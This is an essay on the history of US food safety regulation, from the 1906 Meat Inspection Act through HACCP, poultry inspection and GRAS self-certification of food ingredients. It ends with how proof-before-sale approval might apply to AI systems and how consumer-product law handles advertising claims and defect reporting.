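Roosevelt signed the Meat Inspection Act on 30 June 1906, the same day as the Pure Food and Drug Act, which covered most other foods. Some people expected little from meat inspection. *In Roosevelt's Name We Bust Trusts* (Junod, 2005) reproduces a cartoon from the humour magazine Puck in which tiny inspectors examine one another while the "Beef Trust", critics' name for the big packers, holds bribes behind its back.

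However, the Act gave the department considerable powers. Inspectors could examine animals before slaughter and had to examine every carcass afterwards. They could follow the meat through curing, canning and sausage-making, and the department could set rules for the cleanliness of the building. A firm that wanted to sell across state lines or abroad had to apply for inspection. An official then visited the plant, and inspection began only after the owner had made any changes the official required or firmly promised to make them. Inspectors marked sound carcasses with a purple stamp reading "U.S. Inspected and Passed". Meat without the stamp could not legally enter interstate or foreign trade.

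The mark gave officials much more power over a plant than Britain's public analysts had over a dairyman, who risked only a small fine after the sale. An American inspector could stop a sale by withholding the mark, and the department could stop a plant's whole interstate business by withdrawing its inspectors, both without first proving that the meat had made anyone ill.

In one year the number of inspected plants rose from 163 to 708, and the staff from 981 to 2,290. But Congress could not regulate trade within a state, and the Act exempted farmers and retail butchers. Farrington, the Bureau's assistant chief, estimated that local butchers killed about 26 million animals without federal inspection in 1907, roughly a third of those slaughtered for sale. Indiana's board of health visited 327 such slaughterhouses and found that 23 met its sanitary standards. One large eastern city had three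 inspectors, all former butchers, for 275 such slaughterhouses, which killed nearly two million animals a year.

Federal inspection may even have made the meat from slaughterhouses it didn't cover worse. When an inquirer asked a butcher at one of them what they did with sick cattle, he laughed and asked what everybody did with them. He said that butchers killed there because a federal inspector would have condemned the animals. Farrington was arguing for more inspection and picked examples that supported his case, but owners had an obvious reason to send sick cattle where nobody would inspect them. Congress did not close the gap until 1967, when it required the states to inspect local meat to a standard at least equal to the federal one.

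### Did the packers want the law?

In the 1960s the historian Gabriel Kolko disputed the account that a novel had forced the packers to accept regulation. He argued that large packers had been pressing for federal inspection for twenty years because they needed European customers and resented competitors who escaped inspection. By 1904 the government was inspecting 73 per cent of the big packers' kill. The firms it missed were mostly small, and they lost no money on condemned animals. J. Ogden Armour, head of the largest packer, wrote in March 1906 that inspection "puts the stamp of legitimacy and honesty upon the packer's product". If Kolko is right, the Act was an early case of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it should be checking.

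Kolko also argued that the packers had little to gain from poisoning their customers, who could switch to another brand. Klein and Leffler describe the same incentive, the threat of losing repeat business, but it does little to prevent an illness that customers cannot trace to the sausage that caused it.

Economists who studied the 1891 law found other groups behind it. Libecap (1991), in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*, ties it to the Sherman Act of 1890, the first federal law against monopolies. Cheap refrigerated beef from Chicago was driving local slaughterhouses out of business, and farmers feared the power of the few large firms that bought their cattle. Law and Libecap (2006), in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, conclude that cattlemen and eastern butchers supported inspection to hold the Chicago packers back, while the packers supported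 it to sell abroad. The two sides' expectations about how inspection would affect the home market could not both have been right.

Law and Libecap also studied Senate votes in 1903 and 1906 on the bills that preceded the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906. Producers, reformers and ambitious officials all influenced the outcome. Their disagreements blocked any law for years, until the press scandals of 1905 and 1906 made opposition too politically damaging. None of these groups got quite what it had expected, because none controlled how the agency and the courts would apply the law. The votes were not about meat, but they involved many of the same interests.

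Newman shares Kolko's low opinion of the law but argues that the big packers reshaped a hostile proposal in 1906 rather than asking for the bill. The fight over fees fits this account better than Kolko's. Newman argues that the big packers still profited, because rebuilding a plant to federal standards hurt small firms more. The number of interstate meatpackers fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910. The big packers' share of federally inspected slaughter rose from 60 per cent in 1908 to 69 per cent in 1919, but fell to 58 per cent by 1929.

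Kolko, however, reports that the total number of packing companies rose by 52 per cent between 1899 and 1909. The two figures are compatible if many small firms gave up interstate trade and sold locally, without federal inspection. In that case the Act reduced some consumers' choice of supplier and left others with the kind of meat that Farrington described. Newman also cites an industry estimate that the law added 3 to 5 cents to the price of a pound of meat, though the packers had an obvious interest in blaming the law for high prices. Inspection itself cost about 4 cents per animal, so nearly all of that increase, if it was real, came from rebuilding, condemned carcasses and weaker competition.

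On this evidence, the large packers decided who paid for inspection, and they probably gained on their smaller rivals. But they did not control the inspectors, who condemned their animals and could now enter the rooms where they made sausages.

### Bacteria and the Jack in the Box outbreak

Inspectors in 1906 looked for visible signs of disease. Tuberculosis, for example, alters an animal's glands, and a veterinarian who examines hundreds of carcasses a day can recognise it at a glance. But bacteria such as *Salmonella* and the dangerous strain *E. coli* O157:H7 can live in the gut of a healthy animal and reach the meat when a knife slips or a dirty hide touches it, without changing how the carcass looks or smells.

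Officials knew about *Salmonella* long before they did much about it. In the early 1970s the American Public Health Association sued the Department of Agriculture, arguing that the inspection mark misled people because inspected meat might carry the bacteria. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1974, reasoning that people know how to cook meat safely. American officials had made the same argument about trichinosis a century earlier.

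The argument assumes that the person at risk does the cooking. In the winter of 1992–93, hamburgers from the restaurant chain Jack in the Box made more than 700 people ill in the western United States, and four children died. The meat had passed federal inspection but carried *E. coli* O157:H7, and the restaurants had not cooked it thoroughly enough to kill the bacteria. On a steak, the bacteria stay mostly on the surface, where the heat reaches them first, but grinding mixes them into the middle of the patty and can spread them from one carcass to thousands of patties.

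In 1994 the department declared ground beef containing this strain adulterated, which made it illegal to sell raw. Two years later it changed all meat and poultry inspection with a rule requiring every plant to have a plan based on hazard analysis and critical control points, or HACCP (pronounced "hassip"). Pillsbury had developed this method in the 1960s to make safe food for astronauts.

### One control point, worked through

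A HACCP plan is a safety plan that a company writes for itself and outsiders then verify. The company goes through its process, lists what could go wrong, and picks out the steps where it can prevent the harm. It sets a measurable limit for each of these steps, which are called critical control points.

In a plant that sells cooked hamburger patties, for example, the hazard is *E. coli* and the control point is the oven. Federal rules have allowed such a plant to hold the centre of the patty at 155°F (68°C) for 16 seconds or at 151°F for 41 seconds. These figures imply that killing the bacteria takes about ten times as long for each 10°F drop in temperature.

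Suppose that 16 seconds at 155°F kills all but one in 100,000 bacteria, and that a badly contaminated patty goes in with 1,000. Now suppose the thermometer reads too high, so the oven is cooler than the log shows.

| True temperature at the centre | Tenfold reductions in 16 seconds | Bacteria left in each patty, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 155°F | 5.0 | 0.01 |
| 153°F | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| 150°F | 1.6 | 26 |

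About one patty in a hundred contains a live bacterium after cooking at the correct temperature. Cooking at five degrees too low leaves 26 live bacteria in every patty, which may be enough to make a child ill, and these patties look the same as properly cooked ones.

Besides the limit, the plan therefore has to specify who takes the temperature, how often and with what instrument, and what happens after a low reading. Staff must then hold everything cooked since the last good reading, cook it again or destroy it, and find out what went wrong. Someone regularly checks the thermometer against a reliable one, and the plant keeps the records. The federal inspector reads those records, watches an employee take a reading, and may take another to compare. If the log shows exactly 155°F every half-hour for a month, a good inspector will suspect that somebody made up the readings.

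The main argument for letting the firm write the plan is that it knows its ovens better than any official does. But a firm can leave out a hazard, or set a limit that suits its production schedule, and then follow the plan perfectly. The 1996 rule therefore added a check on results. Government staff would test raw products for *Salmonella*, and plants had to do no worse than the national average.

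### Supreme Beef

Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas company, ground meat it bought from slaughterhouses and sold it raw. A plant like this can keep its meat cold and its machines clean, but because it doesn't cook the meat, it can't reliably kill the bacteria already there when the meat arrives.

On average, 7.5 per cent of ground beef samples tested positive for *Salmonella*, and a plant passed if no more than five samples in a set of 53 did. A plant exactly at the average would pass about 80 per cent of the time, so one failure was weak evidence that a plant was worse than average. An average plant would fail three sets in a row less than 1 per cent of the time. Supreme Beef failed its first set in 1998 with 47 per cent of samples positive and its second in 1999 with about 21 per cent. Partway through the third, the department told the company that it would fail again. The department prepared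 to withdraw its inspectors, which would have closed the plant, and the company sued.

In *Supreme Beef v. USDA* (2001), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled for the company. The law let the department act against meat prepared under "insanitary conditions", which the judges read as conditions in the plant. The department's test also picked up *Salmonella* that was already in the meat when it arrived, so it could fail a clean plant because of its supplier or pass a dirty one. The department also did not treat *Salmonella* as an adulterant in raw meat, since ordinary cooking destroys it.

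The ruling is a defensible reading of a 1906 statute, but in practice it left a gap. The meat had left the slaughterhouse with the mark of inspection on it, and the grinder could cite that mark in its defense. Yet a grinder, unlike a diner, can choose its suppliers and test what they deliver. The department went on testing for *Salmonella* after the ruling, but it now treated a plant's failure mainly as a reason to examine the plant's safety plan more closely.

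### Company staff on the poultry line

Congress made federal poultry inspection compulsory in 1957, and inspectors looked at every bird. Officials first tried to move some of this work to company employees in the 1970s. *The Fox Guarding the Henhouse* (Merck, 2020) takes its title from what inspectors and consumers said about the idea.

The department tried again after 1996, with a pilot scheme in which plant workers sorted the carcasses and federal inspectors supervised the workers. The inspectors' union sued. In 2000 an appeals court held that the law required federal inspectors to inspect carcasses, and that under the scheme they would be inspecting the plant's workers instead. The department then put one inspector at the end of each line, and in 2002 the court accepted the revised scheme. Merck points out that as late as 2002, courts admitted that food-safety law had never clearly defined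 "inspection".

Since 2014, any poultry plant has been able to choose a system of this kind. Company workers remove birds with visible defects, and a federal inspector looks at all the rest, at up to 140 a minute in most plants, which leaves 0.43 seconds for each bird. A second inspector can move around the plant, check records and take samples.

Supporters say that a bruise harms nobody and that inspectors should spend their time on bacteria. The department predicted that the change would prevent nearly 5,000 illnesses a year. Opponents reply that a worker who pulls too many birds off the line must answer to a supervisor, and that nobody can inspect a chicken in less than half a second. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised the department in 2013 for relying on limited data from the pilot. Merck rejects both capture and overregulation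 as explanations and describes a range of ways to divide the work between firms and the state, each with drawbacks. That account seems fair as history. A plant worker can reasonably do the sorting if the inspector uses the time saved to test for bacteria and the department can act on the results, though its power to do so was weak after *Supreme Beef*.

### Daily visits and five-year visits

A slaughterhouse cannot operate without federal inspectors, and a plant that only processes meat gets a visit every working day. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates most other food and inspects it far less often. Food Safety Magazine's *Understanding the Ancestry of the Food Safety Modernization Act* (2011) traces this division to the two Acts of June 1906, only one of which provided for continuous inspection. The division can look absurd, since the Department of Agriculture regulates a frozen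 pizza with pepperoni while the FDA regulates the same pizza with only cheese.

The Mercatus Center's undated paper *Solving Food Safety Problems Without Antiquated Regulation and Inspection* puts the FDA's average at about one visit per plant every five years. A 2011 law set minimums of one visit every three years for high-risk plants in the United States and one every five years for the rest, but the Government Accountability Office reported in January 2025 that the agency had been missing its targets. A sausage factory visited on each of its 250 working days a year would have 1,250 visits in the five years it takes a biscuit factory to have one.

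The 2011 law also made most FDA-regulated plants write their own hazard plans. Outsiders need to verify these plans, but if inspections are five years apart, a plant may change its recipes, machines and managers in between. Private auditors check many of these firms more often, though the firms often pay the auditors themselves.

### Does inspection reduce illness?

Some writers question whether meat inspection ever addressed a real danger. The National Provisioner's *Jungle Jab*, from the meat trade's own press, reports the economist Pasour's view that the 1891 law solved "a largely nonexistent problem". Law and Libecap also found little evidence that dressed beef or canned meat had poisoned many people. But a low number of recorded deaths is weak evidence that meat was safe, because safety is a credence quality, one that buyers can't judge even after eating the meat. Until about 1860 doctors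 mistook trichinosis for rheumatism or typhoid, and the 513 German deaths that Spiekermann reports could be recorded only once doctors could recognise the disease.

The modern case against government inspection is stronger. The Mercatus Center argues that officials cannot know enough about a million food businesses to write good rules for them, and that foodborne illness has hardly changed in thirty years. It attributes recent improvements in food safety to traceback, the tracing of outbreaks to their source. Laboratories can now match bacterial DNA from a patient to bacterial DNA from a factory, and the Center estimates that the firm behind an outbreak is identified more than half the time. Firms that fear lawsuits and recalls then write safety terms into their contracts and inspect their suppliers, sometimes every week. The Center wants governments to spend less on visiting plants and more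 on tracing outbreaks. The record on poultry supports its doubts about inspection. Federal inspectors look at every bird, but the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that poultry caused more deaths than any other type of food between 1998 and 2008.

However, traceback works only for illnesses that are recorded. The CDC has estimated that for each laboratory-confirmed case of *Salmonella*, about 29 others go unconfirmed. A batch of chicken that sickens 60 people may therefore produce two confirmed cases, perhaps in different states, and nobody will call that an outbreak, so its producer has little to fear from a lawsuit. The Mercatus Center itself counts compulsory pasteurisation and the rules for canned food among regulation's successes, and the DNA libraries it praises are largely the work of governments.

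The overall illness rate also combines different trends for the two bacteria. In 2011 the CDC reported that infections with *E. coli* O157 had fallen by nearly half in fifteen years, while *Salmonella* infections had not fallen at all. Selling raw ground beef contaminated with *E. coli* O157 had been illegal since 1994, and inspectors could keep it off the market. For *Salmonella* they had a performance standard that a court had made largely unenforceable. The comparison suggests that the legal limit made the difference, but does not prove it. *Salmonella* also comes from eggs, vegetables and pet reptiles, so cleaner meat could prevent only some infections. After 1993 restaurants also had their own reasons to cook hamburgers properly, which could also have reduced *E. coli* infections.

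In August 2024 the Department of Agriculture proposed barring plants from selling raw chicken or turkey that carried ten or more *Salmonella* cells per gram together with any of the types most likely to cause serious illness. Producers objected to the cost, and the department withdrew the proposal in April 2025. It had already set a limit for one product, raw breaded and stuffed chicken, which customers easily mistake for cooked, but it postponed the testing. After the withdrawal, inspectors still could not ordinarily condemn a chicken for *Salmonella*, though they could condemn one for a visible tumour.

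## Proof of safety before sale, and the exemption for food ingredients

A meat inspector could stop a sale by withholding the inspection stamp, but officials had no such power over medicines or most other food. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned adulterated and misbranded goods from interstate trade. Manufacturers could still sell a product without prior approval. Officials had to find products they thought broke the law, then prove the violation in court.

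The courts made enforcement difficult. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the ban on false labels covered statements about what a medicine was or contained, but not claims that it worked, so the seller of a worthless cancer treatment escaped punishment. Congress then banned false claims of a cure, but only where the government could prove that the seller meant to defraud. Britain's Act of 1860 had a similar weakness. In 1914 the Court considered flour bleached with a gas that left traces of a poison. It ruled that the government had to show that the amount added might injure someone's health, not just that the poison was present.

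A rule that makes the government prove harm favours substances that nobody has studied. Without evidence, the government cannot prove its case, so the product stays on sale, and its maker has little reason to pay for a test that might show harm.

### From Elixir Sulfanilamide to the Act of 1958

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug already sold as tablets. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting solvent. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell and shipped it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It did not test whether the mixture was poisonous, and no law required it to. Diethylene glycol destroys the kidneys, and more than 100 people died, many of them children.

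The FDA sent most of its field staff to trace the bottles, and they recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons that Massengill had made. The agency could legally seize the drug because it was misbranded. The word "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, and the product contained none. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no power to seize it.

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 introduced *proof before sale* for new drugs. Under such a rule, the producer must show a product is safe before selling it, so the regulator need not prove harm afterwards. A drug company had to send the FDA its safety evidence and could start selling after 60 days unless the agency objected.

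The value of the change became clear after a company applied in 1960 to sell the sedative thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who handled the application, had no proof that the drug was dangerous. She thought the evidence of safety was too weak and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. In late 1961 doctors in Europe and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. Under the 1906 Act the drug would already have been on sale in American pharmacies. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring the FDA to actively approve each new drug and companies to provide evidence that it worked.

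Requiring proof before sale can also harm patients. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and that patients had lost more from the missing drugs than they gained from avoiding bad ones. Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962. Patients who die because a drug was delayed are also much harder to identify than those killed by a bad drug, so a regulator may be too cautious without anyone noticing.

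Congress extended the principle to food in the Food Additives Amendment of 1958. A manufacturer that wanted to use a new additive had to petition the FDA with evidence of its safety, and the agency then issued a regulation on how the additive could be used. If a company skipped this step, the government could act against the food merely because the additive lacked approval.

For both drugs and additives, the company normally runs or pays for the tests, and FDA scientists review the results. This is weaker than independent testing, but the reviewers have no stake in the sale and can refuse approval.

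### How a company can exempt its own ingredient

*Whose Burden Is It Anyway?* recounts that legislators debating the 1958 law discussed salt, pepper, sugar and vinegar, which people had eaten for so long that a safety petition seemed pointless. Congress therefore excluded from the definition of "food additive" any substance that is "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) by qualified experts in its intended use.

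The exemption could cover new substances as well as old kitchen staples. A substance introduced after 1957 could qualify on scientific evidence, and the law did not require the FDA to decide whether it did.

Suppose a company wants to put a new bean protein into frozen meals. Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini (2023) describe the process in *Out of balance*. The company has to conclude that competent scientists would be reasonably certain the protein is harmless in that use. It considers how much people are likely to eat, what similar substances they already get from other food, and how large a margin of safety is left. It then gets an opinion from one of its own employees, a consulting firm, or a panel of experts that the company or its consultants have picked. If the opinion is favourable, the company can begin sales without telling the FDA what the protein is or showing the agency any evidence.

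The company may choose to send the FDA a notice. The agency's staff then ask about topics such as manufacturing and toxicity tests. If the answers satisfy them, they reply that they have "no questions", which is an opinion, not an approval. A company that would rather not answer can withdraw the notice. The FDA then confirms that it has stopped evaluating the notice, but the company can keep selling the protein. The agency's only other possible reply is that the notice gives no basis for calling the protein GRAS. A company that kept selling after that reply would risk action for using an unapproved additive.

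Under these rules, a company with strong evidence has a reason to send a notice, because a "no questions" letter reassures customers. A company with weak evidence is better off not sending one, or withdrawing it if the FDA's questions become awkward. The decisions the FDA sees are therefore probably better supported than those it never sees.

HHS, the federal health department, says manufacturers have been free to reach their own GRAS conclusions since 1958, but Perrone (2026), in *FDA’s new additive list isn’t a ban — and won’t be checked*, dates the practice to 1997. The law allowed it from the start, but for some decades companies commonly asked for the FDA's view. In the late 1960s research showed that cyclamate, a sweetener on the GRAS list, caused cancer in rodents. According to *Secret Ingredients*, President Nixon then ordered a review that eventually covered 422 listed substances.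 The FDA also set up a voluntary procedure in which it published each petition, invited comments and affirmed or denied GRAS status. In 1997, short of staff and money, it proposed replacing that procedure with the present notices, which it reviews internally.

### Who judged the ingredients safe

Neltner, Alger and colleagues (2013), in *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food*, examined all 451 notices that companies voluntarily sent to the FDA between 1997 and 2012 and recorded who made each safety judgment. Matouskova and two co-authors later did much the same for 403 notices that the agency completed between 2015 and 2020.

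| Who judged the ingredient safe | 1997–2012 | 2015–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| A panel picked by the manufacturer or its consultants | 64.3% | 57% |
| An employee of the manufacturer | 22.4% | 30% |
| An employee of a consulting firm hired by the manufacturer | 13.3% | 13% |

In the earlier period, no manufacturer used a standing panel chosen by a third party. Neltner and colleagues considered this the least prone to conflicts of interest of the arrangements outside the FDA.

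The same few experts also kept reappearing. In the first study, 216 people filled the 1,004 seats on 290 panels, an average of fewer than five seats each. One person served on 128 panels, and 225 panels (78 per cent) included at least one of the ten busiest experts. In the later study, seven people held 46 per cent of the seats. A managing partner of one consulting firm frequently sat on panels that her firm had organised.

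The FDA published draft advice in 2017 against several of these practices, including letting organisers sit on their own panels. Matouskova and colleagues found that none of the panels from the next three years followed it. The advice was not binding, and companies faced no penalty for ignoring it.

Neither study shows that an expert passed an unsafe ingredient. Neltner and colleagues did not examine whether individual judgments were right, and they acknowledge that people with a financial interest may still act with integrity. Experienced panellists may also know the FDA's criteria better than newcomers. Matouskova and colleagues take the repeated hiring as a strong sign that these experts often agree with the companies. This is plausible, but the records cannot confirm it, because there would normally be no notice if a panel refused to call an ingredient safe. Neltner and Maffini worked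 on both studies, so the two are not fully independent, and their employers at various times included organisations that wanted tighter rules.

Safety decisions that companies never reported to the FDA are a bigger gap. Neltner and colleagues cite an earlier estimate, by a team that included Neltner, that of the more than 10,000 additives allowed in food, manufacturers had cleared about 1,000 without telling the agency. They found only one occasion between 1997 and 2012 when the FDA asked to see a decision it had not been sent. In 2010, after reports of deaths and serious injuries among young drinkers, the agency asked four makers of caffeinated alcoholic drinks whether they had determined that this use of caffeine was GRAS, and none had made a determination.

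### Tara flour and trans fat

In April 2022 the American meal-delivery company Daily Harvest began selling a frozen dish of lentils and leeks. Customers soon reported severe stomach pain and signs of liver damage, and some had their gallbladders removed. The company recalled it in June, about seven weeks after the dish went on sale. The FDA eventually counted 393 reports of illness and 133 hospital admissions.

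Tests for common bacteria and toxins did not explain the illnesses. Daily Harvest then named tara flour, a protein-rich powder made from the seeds of a South American tree, as the likely cause. People had long used a gum from the same seeds to thicken food, but the flour comes from a different part of the seed and had little history as a food in the United States. Nobody had sent the FDA a notice about it. In May 2024, almost two years after the recall, the agency announced that tara flour did not meet the GRAS standard and was an unapproved additive.

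Investigators never proved exactly how the flour made people ill, so the case does not show that an FDA review would have caught the danger. A review would at least have made someone outside the supply chain ask what evidence there was that people could safely eat the flour in these amounts.

People noticed the harm from tara flour because many fell ill quickly after eating one product. Harm that develops slowly is much harder to trace. Partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fat, stayed in American food for decades as GRAS ingredients while evidence built up that they caused heart disease. The FDA withdrew that status only in 2015. Federal health officials had estimated that removing the oils could prevent 3,000 to 7,000 deaths from heart disease a year.

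### The industry's defence

Perrone reports that food companies say their internal reviews are as rigorous as the FDA's. The legal standard of safety is the same whether or not the FDA reviews an ingredient, and a company that wrongly judges one safe can face seizures and lawsuits. Ohlemeier reported in *Meat Institute* (2026) that the Meat Institute, a trade association of packers, wants any reform to keep food affordable and leave room for innovation.

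History supports part of this defence. The FDA and its advisers reviewed only slightly more than 400 substances in the effort that followed the cyclamate ban. If every enzyme and flavouring had to wait for such a review, companies would keep using old ingredients, including some that are worse than the new ones. Requiring a full petition for every minor change in how a company purifies a starch would also take up time that scientists could spend on riskier substances.

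But nobody can check the claim of equal rigour for decisions that companies keep secret. Secrecy is also hard to reconcile with the wording of the exemption because, as Neltner and colleagues point out, general recognition requires common knowledge among the relevant scientists. A company can answer that the underlying studies are public even if its conclusion is not. That may be true of an enzyme with a long record in the scientific literature, but the answer is weak for an ingredient that outside experts have never had reason to consider.

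The exemption has turned a law that requires proof of safety before sale into self-certification, in which a producer declares that its own product meets the legal standard. Other consumer goods are also sold on that basis, but a producer of food ingredients can make the declaration without telling the regulator.

### What became of the 2025 reform

In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the FDA to explore ending companies' ability to affirm their own ingredients as safe. According to *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications* (Masterson, 2026), that order led to the rule the agency proposed in August 2026. The rule would still let companies affirm their own ingredients as safe, but would require them to report when they do.

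Morrison Foerster's *FDA Publishes Proposed Rule to Mandate GRAS Notification* (2026), a law firm's guide for food companies, describes how the process would work. For a new use of an ingredient, the company would have to send the FDA its full safety case. The FDA would take up to 45 days to decide whether the notice was complete enough to file, then 180 days to evaluate it, with two possible extensions of 90 days each. The company could sell the ingredient throughout those 405 days, and could start before it sent the notice. Daily Harvest's dish was on sale for about as long as the FDA would have for the filing decision alone.

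For one year, companies could register ingredients already on the market without sending the safety analysis, though the FDA could ask for it later. They would have to state what each ingredient is, how it is used and that it was on sale before the rule took effect. This requirement would give a company with a doubtful ingredient a reason to rush it into shops before that date.

The FDA would publish a list of the registered ingredients. Susan Mayne, a former head of the agency's food programme, warned in Perrone's report that being listed "would not mean FDA thinks the ingredient is safe". Shoppers could easily assume otherwise, just as buyers in 1906 trusted cans that carried the government's name even though no inspector had opened them.

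The proposal includes no new penalty for failing to notify, although the FDA says it would consider such failures when choosing which substances to investigate. CSPI (2026), a consumer group, called the plan an important step but criticised its weak enforcement and its gap for chemicals already in food. Kyle Diamantas, the FDA's acting commissioner, said that only Congress could make reviews compulsory. Courts may strike down even the duty to notify. In *Self-GRAS No More?* (2026), AGG, another law firm, expects a serious challenge, since the FDA said in 2016 that it had no express authority to require notices.

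Funding is another obstacle. Heidi Overton, the nominee to lead the FDA, said the agency needed more support to run a compulsory system, according to *RFK Jr’s food policy priorities need more resources to implement* (Zimmerman, 2026). In early December 2026 the rule was still a proposal, with public comments due by December 9, and companies could still approve their own ingredients without telling the FDA.

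New York's legislature had tried to go further on existing ingredients with a bill that would have made companies give the state their safety evidence for GRAS ingredients they had not disclosed to the FDA. The state would then have published that evidence. The bill passed the Senate unanimously and the Assembly by 106 votes to 32, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 20 November 2026. In her veto message, quoted in the Post-Journal's *Hochul vetoes food additive, ingredient disclosure bill* (2026), she objected to the cost and said that the federal government should oversee ingredients and was "beginning to take important steps".

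### Proposals for an FDA for AI

Several writers have proposed requiring proof of safety before AI systems are sold. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt argued that some learning algorithms resemble drugs because their makers cannot predict all the effects from the design. He added that lawsuits would be slow and that victims might not be able to show what had gone wrong. Tutt proposed a federal agency that would set standards for algorithms, require disclosure about some, and decide whether to approve the most dangerous before release.

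In 2023 *Safe Before Sale*, a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, developed the idea for foundation models, large AI models that other companies adapt for many purposes. It modelled its proposals on the FDA's treatment of high-risk medical devices. Developers would have to prove safety at several points in a model's life, including before release, and regulators would have access to the evidence. Fees from developers would help pay for the regulators' work, much as Senator Beveridge had wanted packers to pay for meat inspection.

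The AI Now Institute, an American research group, was more cautious in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). It stressed that the FDA's power to refuse approval produces information. Companies run expensive drug trials because they cannot sell without them, and doctors and rival scientists can then learn from the results. It also thought that regulators should ask both whether an AI product works and whether it is safe. A hiring tool that picks applicants no better than chance is unfair to the people it rejects, even if it has no other fault.

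General-purpose models fit this scheme badly because they have no single intended use to test. The FDA approves a drug for a particular condition and dose. If 3,000 patients take it without a serious reaction, the true rate among similar patients is probably below one in 1,000, since a rate that high would produce a clean trial only about 5 per cent of the time. The same arithmetic applies to 3,000 questions put to a chatbot only if later users ask similar questions. Answering homework questions without serious errors is weak evidence of how the model will answer a nurse who asks about a dose.

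One reply is to require proof for each use. A bank would have to show that its loan-scoring system was accurate and fair before using it on applicants, whichever model it used. This gives the tester a definite question to answer and puts the duty on the deployer, who knows how the system will be used. But a deployer may be unable to examine the model. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore wanted checks on both the model and the products that other companies build on it.

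Drugs also have uses that their makers never tested, because American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other conditions. The FDA relies on reports of side effects to find problems that the trials missed. An AI developer could similarly name the uses it had tested and monitor the rest. The comparison is weaker for a chatbot open to the public, because nobody in the doctor's role decides whether it suits the person using it.

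Some dangers can also be tested for without specifying a use. Diethylene glycol is poisonous in any medicine, and a simple animal test would have shown this. Similarly, an evaluator can check whether a model gives practical help with making a biological weapon, whatever the model's intended use. Finding such help would be a good reason to delay release, but failing to find it is less conclusive, because users may phrase requests in ways the evaluator did not try.

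Requiring approval might also protect the largest companies from competition. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that he favoured licences for the most capable models, and critics suspected him of wanting to keep smaller rivals out. The big meatpackers probably gained on their smaller competitors after 1906. A law could spare small developers by covering only the riskiest systems, and it would have to exempt most software anyway because no agency could review all of it.

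Someone would then have to decide which systems were exempt. In 1958 Congress left open who would decide this for food ingredients, and manufacturers came to decide it themselves. An AI developer that could privately classify its new model as a minor update to an approved one would have the same freedom as a company that declares a new ingredient safe and never tells the FDA.

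## Consumer-product law, from backing up claims to suits over chatbots

In the United States, a company can sell most consumer products, including ladders, toasters and chatbots, without the prior safety approval that a new drug needs. Instead, the law requires sellers to have evidence for their advertising claims, tell a regulator about dangerous defects, and compensate people injured by defective products. This is far cheaper than reviewing every product in advance and gets new products to buyers sooner, but it depends on somebody noticing when a seller fails in one of these duties.

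### Evidence before advertising

The drug company Pfizer advertised that its product Un-Burn stopped the pain of sunburn. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive trade practices, complained that Pfizer had no scientific basis for saying so, according to Quimbee's case summary, *In re Pfizer, Inc*. In July 1972 the commissioners ruled that a seller must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, even if the claim turns out to be true. They dismissed the complaint against Pfizer, but the rule survived.

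The commissioners reasoned that a buyer "should not be compelled to enter into an economic gamble" on whether a product works (quoted in BBB National Programs' *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s*). How much evidence a seller needs depends on the type of claim and product, among other things. Hobbs, a lawyer who helped to draft the opinion, describes this as a sliding scale that weighs costs against benefits. A claim that a pill lowers blood pressure needs proper trials, because a false claim could kill someone and the buyer cannot check it, while a claim that a soap smells of lemons needs very little evidence.

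The rule at first treated a factual claim without a reasonable basis as unfair. In 1974 the FTC held that such a claim is also deceptive, according to Arnold & Porter's *Has the FTC Changed the Game on Advertising* (2011), a law firm's account. Three years later the FTC explained that this is because anyone who makes a product claim implies having grounds for it beyond wishful thinking. It reaffirmed the rule in a policy statement after a public review that began in 1983.

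This rule shifts the burden of proof for claims to the company, much as the 1938 Act did for new drugs. The FTC can ask for the company's evidence that a cream works, without having to prove that it doesn't, and if the company has none, the FTC has nearly won the case. That makes the rule well suited to credence qualities.

However, it covers only the claims a seller chooses to make. A company that says nothing about safety needs no evidence of safety, and vague praise such as "the best sleep of your life" is usually too loose to count as a factual claim. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive advertisement. It can order the company to stop, and then seek penalties if the company disobeys.

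### Reporting defects

The Consumer Product Safety Act, also passed in 1972, addressed dangers that don't appear in advertising and created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must tell the CPSC immediately if a product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. "Immediately" means within 24 hours of obtaining the information, and CPSC staff advise companies, "when in doubt, report". A report often leads to a recall, in which the company offers a repair, replacement or refund.

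The duty exists because complaints reach the company first. According to Justia's *Injury and Accident Law*, firms often learn of safety problems "long before the Commission". A manufacturer may have forty letters about collapsing high chairs when each parent who wrote knows of only one collapse.

But the company also decides whether forty complaint letters amount to a defect. Arnold & Porter's *Consumer Product Safety Notification Requirements* (2008) points out that neither the statute nor the CPSC's regulations give an objective standard for when a defect or an unreasonable risk becomes reportable. A firm that doesn't want to find a pattern in its complaints can put off looking for one, although it risks a penalty if the CPSC later decides it should have reported.

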